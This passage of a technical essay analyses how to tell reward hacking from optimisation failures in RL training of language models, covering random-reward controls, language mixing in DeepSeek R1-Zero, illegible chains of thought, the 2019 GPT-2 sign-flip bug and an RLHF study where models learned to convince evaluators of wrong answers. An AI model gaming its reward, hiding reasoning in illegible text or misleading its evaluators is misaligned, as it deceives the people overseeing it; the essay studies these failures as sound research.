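It's also unclear how the high scores lead the student *into* loops. Each update reinforces a token only according to its own advantage, so high scores later in a loop don't directly reinforce the token that started it. Training may instead teach the student to continue a loop once it has started, as the teacher would, so that fewer loops end. The cause would still be a bad target rather than a broken optimiser.

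*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* reports that giving the student's tokens one fixed negative advantage worked as well as using the teacher's scores. The same substitution could serve as another control in Cui's set-up. If the student still collapsed into loops, the teacher's preference for loops couldn't be necessary for the collapse.

### Replacing the reward

Suppose a run ends in keyword-stuffed gibberish. If a second run with another developer's reward model stays readable, the original reward model is the likely cause. If the gibberish returns, the cause may be the optimiser, the starting model, or a flaw that both reward models share.

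In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), training on a set of professional questions made answers longer with every grader model tested. The average length grew to about 4,900 tokens, from about 1,900 on legal questions and 2,400 on finance questions. The graders may all overrate long answers, but the runs also shared a reward set-up and had no effective KL penalty, so the experiment can't show which of these made the answers longer.

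A new reward can also change how stable training is. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) trained search agents on two rewards. *Exact match* gives credit only for the correct answer in the expected wording, whereas *F1* gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 made training less stable and answers slightly longer, at 2.85 tokens on average instead of 2.42. The model trained on F1 also scored lower on F1 in validation than the model trained on exact match, which fits unstable training better than an agent successfully padding its answers to gain overlap.

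The raw rewards from two such runs aren't directly comparable, so a judge not used in training has to rate both. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), adding a small bonus for correct formatting gave the highest peak training reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%. The extra reward came partly from well-formatted wrong answers.

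Changing one term of a reward isolates a cause more precisely than replacing the whole reward. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) trained models to reason briefly, giving every run the same bonus for short correct answers and varying only a length penalty on wrong answers. Any penalty above zero, even 0.01, led to a collapse in which the reasoning became very short and accuracy fell. Without the penalty, the main collapse disappeared but some runs still degenerated at random, so the penalty was one cause of collapse but not the only one.

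### Rewards without information

With a constant reward, GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. If the text still changes, the cause must be a bug or another part of the training code, such as the KL penalty.

Random rewards do produce updates, but these should have no preferred direction. If the advantage A is independent of the answer y, the average update is

E[ A ∇ log π(y|x) ] = E[A] · E[ ∇ log π(y|x) ] = 0,

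where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the model's parameters that makes y more likely. Its average is zero because probabilities always add up to one, so raising some must lower others.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. With spurious rewards, the model also reasoned by writing code, without running it, in over 90% of its answers, up from 65%.

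Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. If GRPO clips at 20%, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before clipping stops the increase. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its rise. Clipping does limit how far either token can fall. Random rewards therefore tend to make common tokens more common. The same bias could favour loops, since their tokens become very probable once the loop is under way.

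Others have replicated the gains but dispute the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. On a new benchmark that the models couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that spurious rewards activate memorised answers.

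Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several papers, including Shao's, underestimated the starting models' accuracy, which would exaggerate the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy.

Memorisation can't fully explain the gains from random rewards either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two checkpoints of the model OLMo-2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint supplied the answers, it gained an average of 0.6 percentage points over 16 runs, while the later one gained 4.5. The difference must therefore come from the checkpoints themselves.

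In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

A change in a model's writing during RL doesn't show that the reward favoured it. If language mixing spreads just as fast under random rewards as under the real ones, the reward's content isn't needed to explain the spread. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a diagnostic control.

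Finding loops in the control shows only that they can arise without an informative reward, since a real reward can suppress degenerate text that random rewards would leave alone. The control also needs several runs, because a single run can produce most of an average gain. In Mao's experiment, the later checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 points across 16 runs, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, and the other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

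### Changing only the numerics

The FP16 experiment by Qi and colleagues is the template for this test because the collapse disappeared while the reward stayed the same. If the policy had been exploiting its reward, more accurate updates should have allowed the exploitation to continue, or even made it easier.

Changing the optimisation algorithm is less informative. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately absurd reward to train models that answer questions about images. The reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. With GRPO, a judge classified 48–53% of the answers as reward hacking, depending on the model's size. With RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, the figure was 67–68%. Both algorithms used the same flawed reward, but GRPO exploited it more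 slowly. Less degenerate text after a change of algorithm could therefore mean that the new algorithm exploits a flawed reward more slowly, not that the change repaired the optimiser.

### Does a failed fix identify the cause?

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a run in which a plausible fix failed. The model was a small agent that searched for information before answering. Its reward was F1 plus a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages, minus penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. A wrong answer could still earn the bonus and avoid the penalties.

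At step 500, the agent's average exact-match rate on held-out questions was about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training score had climbed to about 0.50 while exact match had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the training score collapsed as answers grew past the length limit and got cut off. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse recurred at step 1,416. He concludes that the root cause was the structure of the reward, not length.

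The evidence supports only part of this conclusion. The rising score and falling accuracy by step 1,000 do look like exploitation. But the failed fix shows only that doubling the limit wasn't enough. Unstable updates or a bias in the loss could still have caused the later collapse. If the second run continued from a checkpoint near step 1,302, the policy may also have been damaged before the limit changed. The later collapse also looks different from the earlier exploitation because the training score fell too.

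Verma's other experiments complicate his explanation further. His eventual remedy was to scale the bonus and penalties by how correct the answer was. When he later removed this scaling, the run got worse but didn't collapse. A run with F1 alone collapsed by about step 600 and made excessive tool calls. So rewarding good behaviour in wrong answers didn't always lead to collapse, and wasn't necessary for it. These are one author's runs, and they may have differed in ways other than the reward. Repeating the original run several times with and without the scaling, keeping everything else the same, would provide much stronger evidence.

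Researchers can sometimes test the effect of a length limit without retraining the model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose responses grew until they averaged about 250 tokens, against a limit of 256. The share of responses with a properly formatted final answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have reached the limit before giving one. Evaluating the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish these explanations.

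### Comparing with the model before training

RL may not have introduced the degenerate text. In Cui's student model, 4.2% of answers were already severely repetitive before training. To measure what RL added, a developer can run the checkpoints from before and after RL on the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, and compare each pair of answers.

Yao and colleagues developed such a measure for models that should answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One of their rewards scored only the structure of the output and strongly encouraged refusals. They compared the trained model with its starting checkpoint and calculated two rates:

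- the *reward hacking rate*, the share of all trained answers that a judge model classified as hacking
- the *newly rewarded failure rate*, the same share among prompts where the trained model's answer had a higher proxy reward than the starting model's

The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, had a reward hacking rate of 42.6% and an even higher newly rewarded failure rate. The gains in reward were therefore concentrated among the failures, which is good evidence that the reward favoured failures.

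Yao and colleagues conclude that RL created new failures, but this doesn't follow from the two rates alone. Suppose the starting model wrongly refuses 40 of 100 questions, and training's only effect is to shorten these refusals, which raises their reward. The reward hacking rate is then 40% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 100%, although there are no new failures. A failure is new only if the starting model answered the same prompt acceptably.

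Yao and colleagues used a judge to score answers on a ten-point scale. After RL, the average score fell by 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest, so the answers did get worse. They also report that 54.9% of the largest model's answers scored lower than the starting model's. That figure is harder to interpret because two random answers from the same model would also differ, and either could score lower. Comparing two sets of answers from the starting model would show how many "worse" answers to expect by chance.

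The judge and the trained models both belonged to the Qwen family, so they may share some errors. Loops can be detected without relying on the judge by counting repeated phrases. Doing this for several samples per prompt from each checkpoint would show whether RL made loops more common.

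## Is language mixing exploitation, a failure or neither?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that made language mixing well known, started as a base model that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek then trained it with GRPO to solve problems in areas such as maths and coding. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward combined an automatic check of the final answer with a check of the format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models to prevent reward hacking.

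Exploitation is an unlikely explanation for R1-Zero's language mixing, because a reward based only on the final answer and the format gives a half-Chinese chain of thought the same score as its English translation. If mixing raised the reward, it must have done so by making the final answer correct more often, which is what the reward is meant to measure. The remaining explanations are that mixing is useful, that it is neutral drift, or that it is an optimisation failure.

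*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on R1-Zero and its successor, attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese. That training explains why R1-Zero could mix languages, but not why reinforcement learning would make mixing more common.

### What did the language-consistency reward cost?

For the successor, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for language consistency:

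language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

If a chain of thought for an English prompt has 200 words and 30 of them are Chinese, the language reward is 0.85. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the two rewards are added. Writing entirely in English would raise the language reward by 0.15, so mixing in this much Chinese increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points.

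(The ratio is a proxy too. Adding 100 words of English filler to the same chain of thought would raise it from 0.85 to 0.90 without removing any Chinese.)

DeepSeek reported a slight loss of performance from the language reward. The loss is weak evidence that mixing helps, although researchers often cite it as such, because an extra reward can lower accuracy even if mixing is useless. For example, when all eight answers in a group are correct, GRPO would learn nothing from the group without the language reward, but the reward makes it magnify small differences in language into a full-sized update unrelated to correctness.

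Comparing the finished models doesn't show how much the language reward reduces performance either, because R1 had both the language reward and additional training. Nature Asia (2025) gives their scores on a maths benchmark as 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1. R1 still mixes languages occasionally.

### Did mixed answers earn more reward?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tracked language mixing through a single RLVR run in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, applying GRPO to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small reasoning model that Qi and colleagues used in their FP16 tests. Li and colleagues had each checkpoint they took from the run answer English problems from MATH-500. They removed formulas and symbols, then counted an answer as mixed if it switched between English and Chinese.

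| Training step | Mixed answers | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 | +0.157 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 | +0.138 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 | +0.255 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 | +0.240 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 | −0.056 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – | – |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | – | – |

Up to step 800, language mixing looks useful. Mixed answers score higher and become more common, and the average score of all answers rises from about 0.32 to 0.62. Li and colleagues conclude that GRPO reinforced mixing because mixed answers had higher advantages. The rising scores are hard to reconcile with an optimisation failure.

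The samples are small, though. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each row probably describes 64 answers, with only 16 mixed answers at step 0 and nine single-language answers at step 1,200. The difference at any one checkpoint, including the negative one, could easily be chance. Mixed answers were ahead at all of the first four checkpoints, which is more persuasive.

The comparison may also be between answers to different problems. Li and colleagues describe it as a comparison within groups, but their "group average" matches the average of all the answers at each checkpoint. If those answers came from several problems, mixed answers may have scored higher partly because mixing was more common on easier problems. The reward-gap test avoids this by holding the prompt fixed.

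Even a gap on the same prompt wouldn't show that the Chinese words themselves helped. The editing test can't show this here either, because translating the Chinese leaves the final answer, and therefore the score, unchanged. The test would only work if the model continued from the translated passage and produced a new final answer.

### Did R1-Zero really mix more than R1?

Li and colleagues also tested finished models on MATH-500, using Chinese and English versions of each problem. The table gives the results for Chinese prompts. With English prompts, none of these models mixed languages in more than 0.6% of its answers.

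| Model | Answers with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (no RLVR) | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no RLVR) | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |

Li and colleagues found that R1-Zero switched languages in fewer answers than R1, although DeepSeek had trained R1 with a language reward to reduce the mixing seen in R1-Zero. The researchers suggest this may be because they always took the most probable next token when generating answers.

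Which model is more consistent also depends on the measure. R1-Zero switched languages much less often than R1, but the share of its tokens in the other language was more than twice as large. R1 was therefore more consistent by token share, which is close to DeepSeek's own measure. DeepSeek's reward is based on words rather than switches, so R1 could repeatedly put an English term into a Chinese sentence and lose very little reward.

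The models trained with RLVR generally mixed languages more than the related models trained without it. But the two groups also differed in other parts of their training, such as supervised fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues call their claim about RLVR preliminary.

### What happens when a model must use one language?

To test whether mixing affects accuracy, Li and colleagues stopped QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, from writing English words in response to Chinese prompts by masking the English tokens at each step. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to about 85%, a net loss of 28 of the 500 problems (p = 0.0017 in a paired test).

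On Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in problems from Chinese college entrance exams, the same restriction *raised* accuracy. Li and colleagues think this is because the model reasons better in Chinese on these problems but still switches to English out of habit.

Masking isn't a clean measure of the benefit of mixing, because it also disturbs the text. Suppose the model is writing in Chinese that division by zero is "undefined", and gives a probability of 0.9 to the English word and 0.05 to all the Chinese alternatives combined. With English masked, it has to continue from a word it would otherwise have chosen only one time in 20. That might hurt the solution even if English has no advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this hard constraint may lower performance by itself. A useful control would be to mask equally probable *Chinese* words equally often and see how far accuracy falls.

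Li and colleagues also changed one switch at a time. They generated the rest of a solution with and without the switch, and checked whether the final answer was correct in each case. In the part of the MATH-500 data that they set aside for testing, 241 switches turned a wrong answer into a correct one, 204 did the opposite, and 1,699 made no difference. For Gaokao Cloze as a whole, the numbers were 382, 268 and 2,020. (Some of these were artificial switches, which the researchers inserted where the model was undecided between languages.)

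So more than three-quarters of the switches didn't affect whether the answer was correct. Some of the others probably affected it only by chance, since changing any word can change how a long solution continues. On MATH-500, helpful switches only slightly outnumbered harmful ones, which is closer to neutral drift than the 5.6-point drop suggests.

Still, the effect of switching languages is partly predictable. Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state whether a switch would help, then used it to block some switches and force others. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze. The standard deviations across five data splits were 1.01 and 2.12, so the gains are uncertain. On Gaokao Cloze, about two-thirds of the interventions encouraged English, even though banning English had also helped.

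Different switches may well have different explanations. QwQ-32B-Preview's tokenizer encodes "undefined" as one token, whereas the Chinese alternatives take two and can be ambiguous, so switching to the English word could be a small improvement. The model also ends Chinese solutions with the English words "Final Answer", which looks more like a pattern learned from its training data. When stuck, it sometimes switches language completely, but often still fails to solve the problem.

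Other evidence also suggests that the choice of language can matter. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, trained models to choose one reasoning language for each problem. They generated solutions in English and another language, kept whichever led to the better answer, and fine-tuned the models on the solutions they kept. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, accuracy rose by 1.10 points for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, 1.08 for the 14-billion model and 0.45 for the 32-billion model.

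These models learned from selected examples rather than by reinforcement learning, and they didn't learn to switch languages mid-solution. The result therefore supports choosing a suitable language more than mixing languages. The largest model gained only a little, which suggests that the choice of language matters less as models get better at maths, although the middle-sized model benefited most on a harder maths set.

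### Can mixing spread to prompts where it doesn't help?

A model may use a second language on one kind of prompt because training rewarded that language on another kind. To show this, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a small Gemma model on easy multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by the tag "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered A questions correctly and refused B questions when it reasoned in English, and did the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese.

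The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on B questions only. The reward depended on the final answer and ignored the language of the reasoning.

| | A questions, before | A questions, after | B questions, before | B questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in Chinese | 40% | 95% | 42% | 97% |
| Correct answers | 55% | 11% | 38% | 87% |

Chinese reasoning spread to the A questions, where it made the model fail. Before reinforcement learning, the model refused 98% of A questions when it reasoned in Chinese and answered 90% correctly when it reasoned in English. The reward gap for Chinese would have been about −0.9 on A questions, but the reward on B questions drove the change. The KL penalty also applied only to B questions.

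The experiment is artificial, because supervised training had tied each language to success on one tag and refusal on the other. It shows that this kind of spread is possible, but not that it happened in R1-Zero. Still, it suggests that mixing on easy prompts could be a side effect of generalisation. A model that learned to switch languages because it helped on hard problems could carry the habit over to prompts where it's useless or even harmful.

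### Does higher reward require stranger language?

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), the claim is much stronger. Sullivan and Koller argue that limiting how far a model's language drifts from human language also limits its reward. They define drift by comparing the policy π with a distribution P of what people would write. For a prompt x, a chain of thought z and an answer y, the drift is the average over prompts of

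Σ P(z, y|x) log( P(z, y|x) / π(z, y|x) ),

where the sum covers every possible pair of chain of thought and answer. The drift is large when the policy gives a very low probability to something that people would write fairly often.

Sullivan and Koller first prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift. Their proof uses a strange policy that always gives the correct answer but precedes it with the chain of thought that people are least likely to write. They mix the starting model with this policy, giving the strange policy a weight of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. The reward never falls, because the strange policy is always correct. But the probability of every ordinary chain of thought shrinks towards zero, so the drift grows without limit.

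Supervised training puts a finite limit on this drift, though not necessarily a small one, as long as its loss never rises above the starting value. The loss measures how well the model predicts a fixed distribution of examples, so it would become very large if the model gave almost no probability to a chain of thought from that distribution.

These results concern what training *could* do while maintaining its reward or loss. Sullivan and Koller note that the results don't show that RLVR causes drift. A reward that ignores the chain of thought allows neutral drift, but something still has to cause it.

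The claim about reward rests on the third theorem, which states that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher average reward. The proof starts from the best possible policy, which always gives the correct answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so this policy assigns zero probability to things people write, and its drift is infinite. Any policy with finite drift can then earn more reward by moving slightly towards the best one.

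The chain of thought plays no necessary part in this argument. Suppose that people and the model write exactly the same readable working, that people then answer correctly 90% of the time, and that the model is wrong with probability e. The drift is

0.9 log( 0.9 / (1 − e) ) + 0.1 log( 0.1 / e ).

If developers limit drift to 1 nat, the error rate, e, can still fall to about 0.0000018. The theorem is correct here, since a looser limit would allow even fewer errors. But the limit causes fewer than two extra errors per million answers, and the model's language hasn't changed at all.

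Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift can lie in the answers, but they argue that this still counts as language drift. On a very hard problem, people mostly write faulty working and reach wrong answers. If a model wrote the same faulty working and then gave correct answers, its words would have to mean something different from what people mean by them.

The model could instead write the *correct* working that a few people would have written, in ordinary English. It would be right more often than the average person without becoming harder to read.

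Sullivan and Koller don't test this theorem experimentally, and they leave open how much a practical limit on drift would reduce reward. DeepSeek's slight loss of performance is consistent with the theorem, but adding a competing reward could also explain it. Sullivan and Koller also doubt that language mixing is genuine drift, because bilingual people mix languages too.

### Did RLVR make reasoning harder to follow?

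Sullivan and Koller tested whether RLVR leads to more drift than supervised training. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models on GSM8K with each method, using five random seeds. They then cut each chain of thought off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and gave the fragments to three other language models. These models didn't see the question and had to guess the trained model's final answer. Sullivan and Koller counted the reasoning as more legible when the models guessed that answer more often.

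The table gives the area between the two legibility curves, with negative numbers meaning that RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

| Model | Best checkpoints | Checkpoints with similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Sullivan and Koller think that drift happens when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had solved very few. The explanation fits the results, but there were only three models, and the contrast depends on Qwen, which may differ from the other two in other ways.

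The printed examples are also far from gibberish. After RLVR, Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" when the question gave the price of grooming a dog. It also tended to restate the facts in stiff sentences before calculating. This could change how early a reader can guess the answer, so the measure may reflect the order of the working as well as its clarity. None of these examples mixes languages, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about mixing.

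### What does illegible reasoning contribute?

Larger reasoning models sometimes write text that is much harder to follow. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. When Jose gave a model only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell sharply.

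This suggests that the model was using the illegible parts, perhaps to record intermediate results in a private shorthand. But removing them also shortens the reasoning and breaks its connections, so the experiment needs a control that removes equally long stretches of ordinary text, as when cutting out a loop. If someone can work out what the illegible passages mean, replacing them with plain translations would test whether their wording matters.

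The experiment also can't show that illegible reasoning works better than legible reasoning. A model that relies on illegible text will do worse when that text is removed, but it might have done just as well with legible text. Jose sampled many answers to the same questions and found no real correlation between illegibility and performance. Pooling all the questions could have been misleading, because illegible text was more common on harder ones. The result is roughly what we would expect if the reward gap were zero, so it favours neutral drift over a useful departure.

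Even with a zero gap in the finished model, illegible reasoning may have helped earlier in training and then stopped making a difference. Jose thinks reinforcement learning is the likely source, because DeepSeek-V3 almost never writes such text. One possible cause is unstable training that damaged the model, which would be an optimisation failure. Another is that training reinforced tokens that weren't really part of the reasoning.

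Some of the illegible text may not come from training. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated Jose's test of R1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, changing only the company that ran the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original test, 29.4% of answers scored above 7, while in the new one none scored above 5. Both companies apparently ran R1 with the same 8-bit number format, so coarser rounding at one of them is not an obvious explanation. Running the same weights with different software is therefore a useful check before attributing strange text to a reward.

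### Hidden reasoning and text for users

Language mixing in hidden reasoning is usually not exploitation when the reward checks only the final answer. The mixing early in Li and colleagues' training run was probably useful, though the samples were small. Most individual switches seem neutral, and some mixing on easy prompts may be a side effect of training on harder ones. R1-Zero's mixing was probably a combination of these. DeepSeek's language reward slightly reduced performance, but that doesn't establish how much of the mixing was useful.

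Illegible reasoning is a less certain case. The model may depend on it, but there is little evidence that it works better than legible reasoning, and it could also be the result of neutral drift or damage from unstable training.

Text written for users has to meet a different standard, because an answer is bad if the user can't read it. When Ye and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B maths questions in Swahili, it answered in Swahili only 26.4% of the time. An English answer with the correct number would pass a check that covers only the final number, but it might not help someone who reads only Swahili.

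Exploitation is also more plausible in text written for users, because developers often use learned reward models to score it during training. R1's final stage of reinforcement learning used such models for general tasks, while R1-Zero's training did not use them. The reward-gap test can identify exploitation here, with the intended readers as the held-out judges. If mixed answers earn lower rewards than single-language ones, faulty updates or a habit carried over from the hidden reasoning are better explanations. If the user also mixes English and Chinese, a mixed answer may be what they wanted.

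## What did the sign-flip bug of 2019 show?

A model can also go badly wrong while writing readable text. This happened at OpenAI in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue excerpts from novels in a positive and happy way. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only after it had finished.

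Nearly everything public about the incident comes from one paragraph by Ziegler and colleagues, which OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) repeats almost word for word. Neither includes the faulty code, a sample of the text or a reward curve. Popular versions add details that these sources lack. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* (2024), a video script by Jai and Writer, says a single researcher made a typo before going home for the night, though it also says that OpenAI never revealed exactly what happened.

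### Why explicit text and not just gloomy text?

The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and not to choose it even if it was cheerful. Because labellers picked the best of four continuations, a rule like this can give explicit text a far lower score than merely sad text.

Suppose labellers compare one continuation with three ordinary ones that the reward model scores at 0. If they pick a gloomy continuation one time in ten, the reward model gives it a score of about −1.1. If they pick an explicit one only one time in a thousand, its score is about −5.8. If a bug then flips the sign of these scores but leaves a normal KL penalty with β = 0.5, the best policy makes gloomy text 9 times as likely as before, relative to ordinary text, and explicit text about 110,000 times as likely. The policy would produce more explicit text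 than gloomy text even if the reference model wrote gloomy text a thousand times as often as explicit text.

The KL penalty would not necessarily have prevented this. A policy that writes only explicit text can stay within the 10-nat KL target used in the sentiment runs if the reference model writes such text in about one of every 22,000 continuations. That seems plausible for a model trained on novels. One published continuation from the model before reinforcement learning mentions a "sexy little dress".

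### The four combinations of signs

If the reward's sign is flipped but the KL penalty is intact, the best policy is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(−r(x, y)/β), by the same derivation as for the normal reward. This policy reweights text that the reference model ρ already writes, so the text stays fluent.

Flipping the penalty instead turns it into a bonus for moving away from the reference model. KL divergence is convex, which here means that a mixture of two policies never does better than the better of the two. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on a single answer, the one with the highest value of

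±r(y) − β log ρ(y),

where the sign in front of r depends on whether the reward is flipped too. The second term is largest for the least probable text.

For example, suppose that a model can give four answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability under ρ | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 0 |
| Cheerful | 20% | +2 |
| Explicit | 0.1% | −3 |
| Gibberish | e⁻²⁰⁰ | −1 |

With β = 0.25, the four combinations of signs have these best policies:

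| Reward | KL term | Training maximises the average of | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Penalty | r − β log(π/ρ) | 99.9% cheerful |
| Flipped | Penalty | −r − β log(π/ρ) | 99.5% explicit |
| Normal | Bonus | r + β log(π/ρ) | 100% gibberish |
| Flipped | Bonus | −r + β log(π/ρ) | 100% gibberish |

In the last two rows, gibberish gets a bonus of 0.25 × 200 = 50 points for being improbable, so its proxy reward hardly matters.

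A real run wouldn't jump straight to gibberish, because the policy learns only from text it samples. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every log ratio is zero and the bonus has no effect. Once training makes some odd token a little more likely, the bonus rewards that increase, and the reward grows as the token becomes more common.

The rule that Ziegler and colleagues used to adjust β would make a sign flip in the KL penalty worse. Whenever the KL divergence is above its target, the rule raises β by up to 2% per adjustment. A higher β normally pulls the policy back, but if the penalty has become a bonus, it pushes the policy further away. The divergence would then stay above its target, and β could double every 35 adjustments.

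### Why did a second flip keep the text fluent?

The table seems to show that flipping only the reward gives fluent explicit text, while flipping both the reward and the KL penalty gives gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues say the opposite, that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text and that the flipped KL penalty made the 2019 bug different.

The wording makes sense if "the reward" that the bug flipped was the *combined* reward R, which already contains the KL penalty. Negating R flips both terms and produces gibberish, as the researchers say it usually would. If the bug also reversed the penalty inside R, the two changes to the penalty cancel:

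−( r + β log(π/ρ) ) = −r − β log(π/ρ).

This is the second row of the table, where the reward is reversed but the penalty still works. Jai and Writer give the same account. It is a reconstruction, since the faulty code isn't public, but it fits both halves of the researchers' explanation. On the literal reading, the model would have had to stay fluent while training rewarded it for improbable text.

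### What would the tests have found?

If the reconstruction is right, the average log ratio per token at the 10-nat target would have been far lower than in the earlier gibberish example. A search for text with very low probability under the reference model could therefore easily have missed the explicit continuations.

People would have objected to the text at once. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, some of the comparisons were between two continuations from the current policy and two from the reference model. In a run like this one, the policy would have lost almost every time. The researchers also proposed that any labeller should be able to halt training, which suggests that labellers were seeing the explicit text as it got worse.

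More labels wouldn't have corrected the language model. They would have made the reward model better at identifying text that people reject, and the flipped sign would have trained the language model to produce that text.

In the four-answer example, the reward gap for explicit text is −3 on the proxy reward and, at the start of training, +3 on the effective objective. The second gap shrinks during training because the KL penalty on explicit text grows as it becomes more common. Under the best policy, explicit and ordinary answers both have a combined value of about 1.27, so the gap is zero. The gap on the effective objective is therefore most informative early in a run.

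Late in a run, the log ratios are more useful. By the earlier formula, the best policy for a normal reward has a log ratio that rises by 1/β for each extra point of proxy reward. With a flipped reward, the log ratio *falls* at the same rate. In the example, the explicit answer's log ratio ends up 12 nats above the ordinary answer's, when the formula for the normal reward predicts 12 nats below. A broken optimiser would be unlikely to produce such a regular relationship.

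The optimiser worked, and the reward model gave explicit text a low score, as the labellers wanted. So this was neither an optimisation failure nor a case of the model exploiting a flawed reward model, and a more accurate reward model would not have prevented it.

The output wasn't degenerate text either, because it was fluent. But negating R without also flipping the sign of the KL penalty would have produced gibberish with a low proxy reward. Someone who saw only the text and the reward curve could easily blame unstable updates.

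### Did missing text cause a well-known case of reward hacking?

A bug can also deprive the reward of information without flipping any sign. Researchers disagree about whether this happened in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports that RLHF made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. It describes this as an unintended result of a "standard RLHF pipeline", unlike experiments that deliberately provoke deception.

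In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately on two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and the other to general chat preferences. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned reward for passing the two simplest tests. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes to judge each program.

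| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

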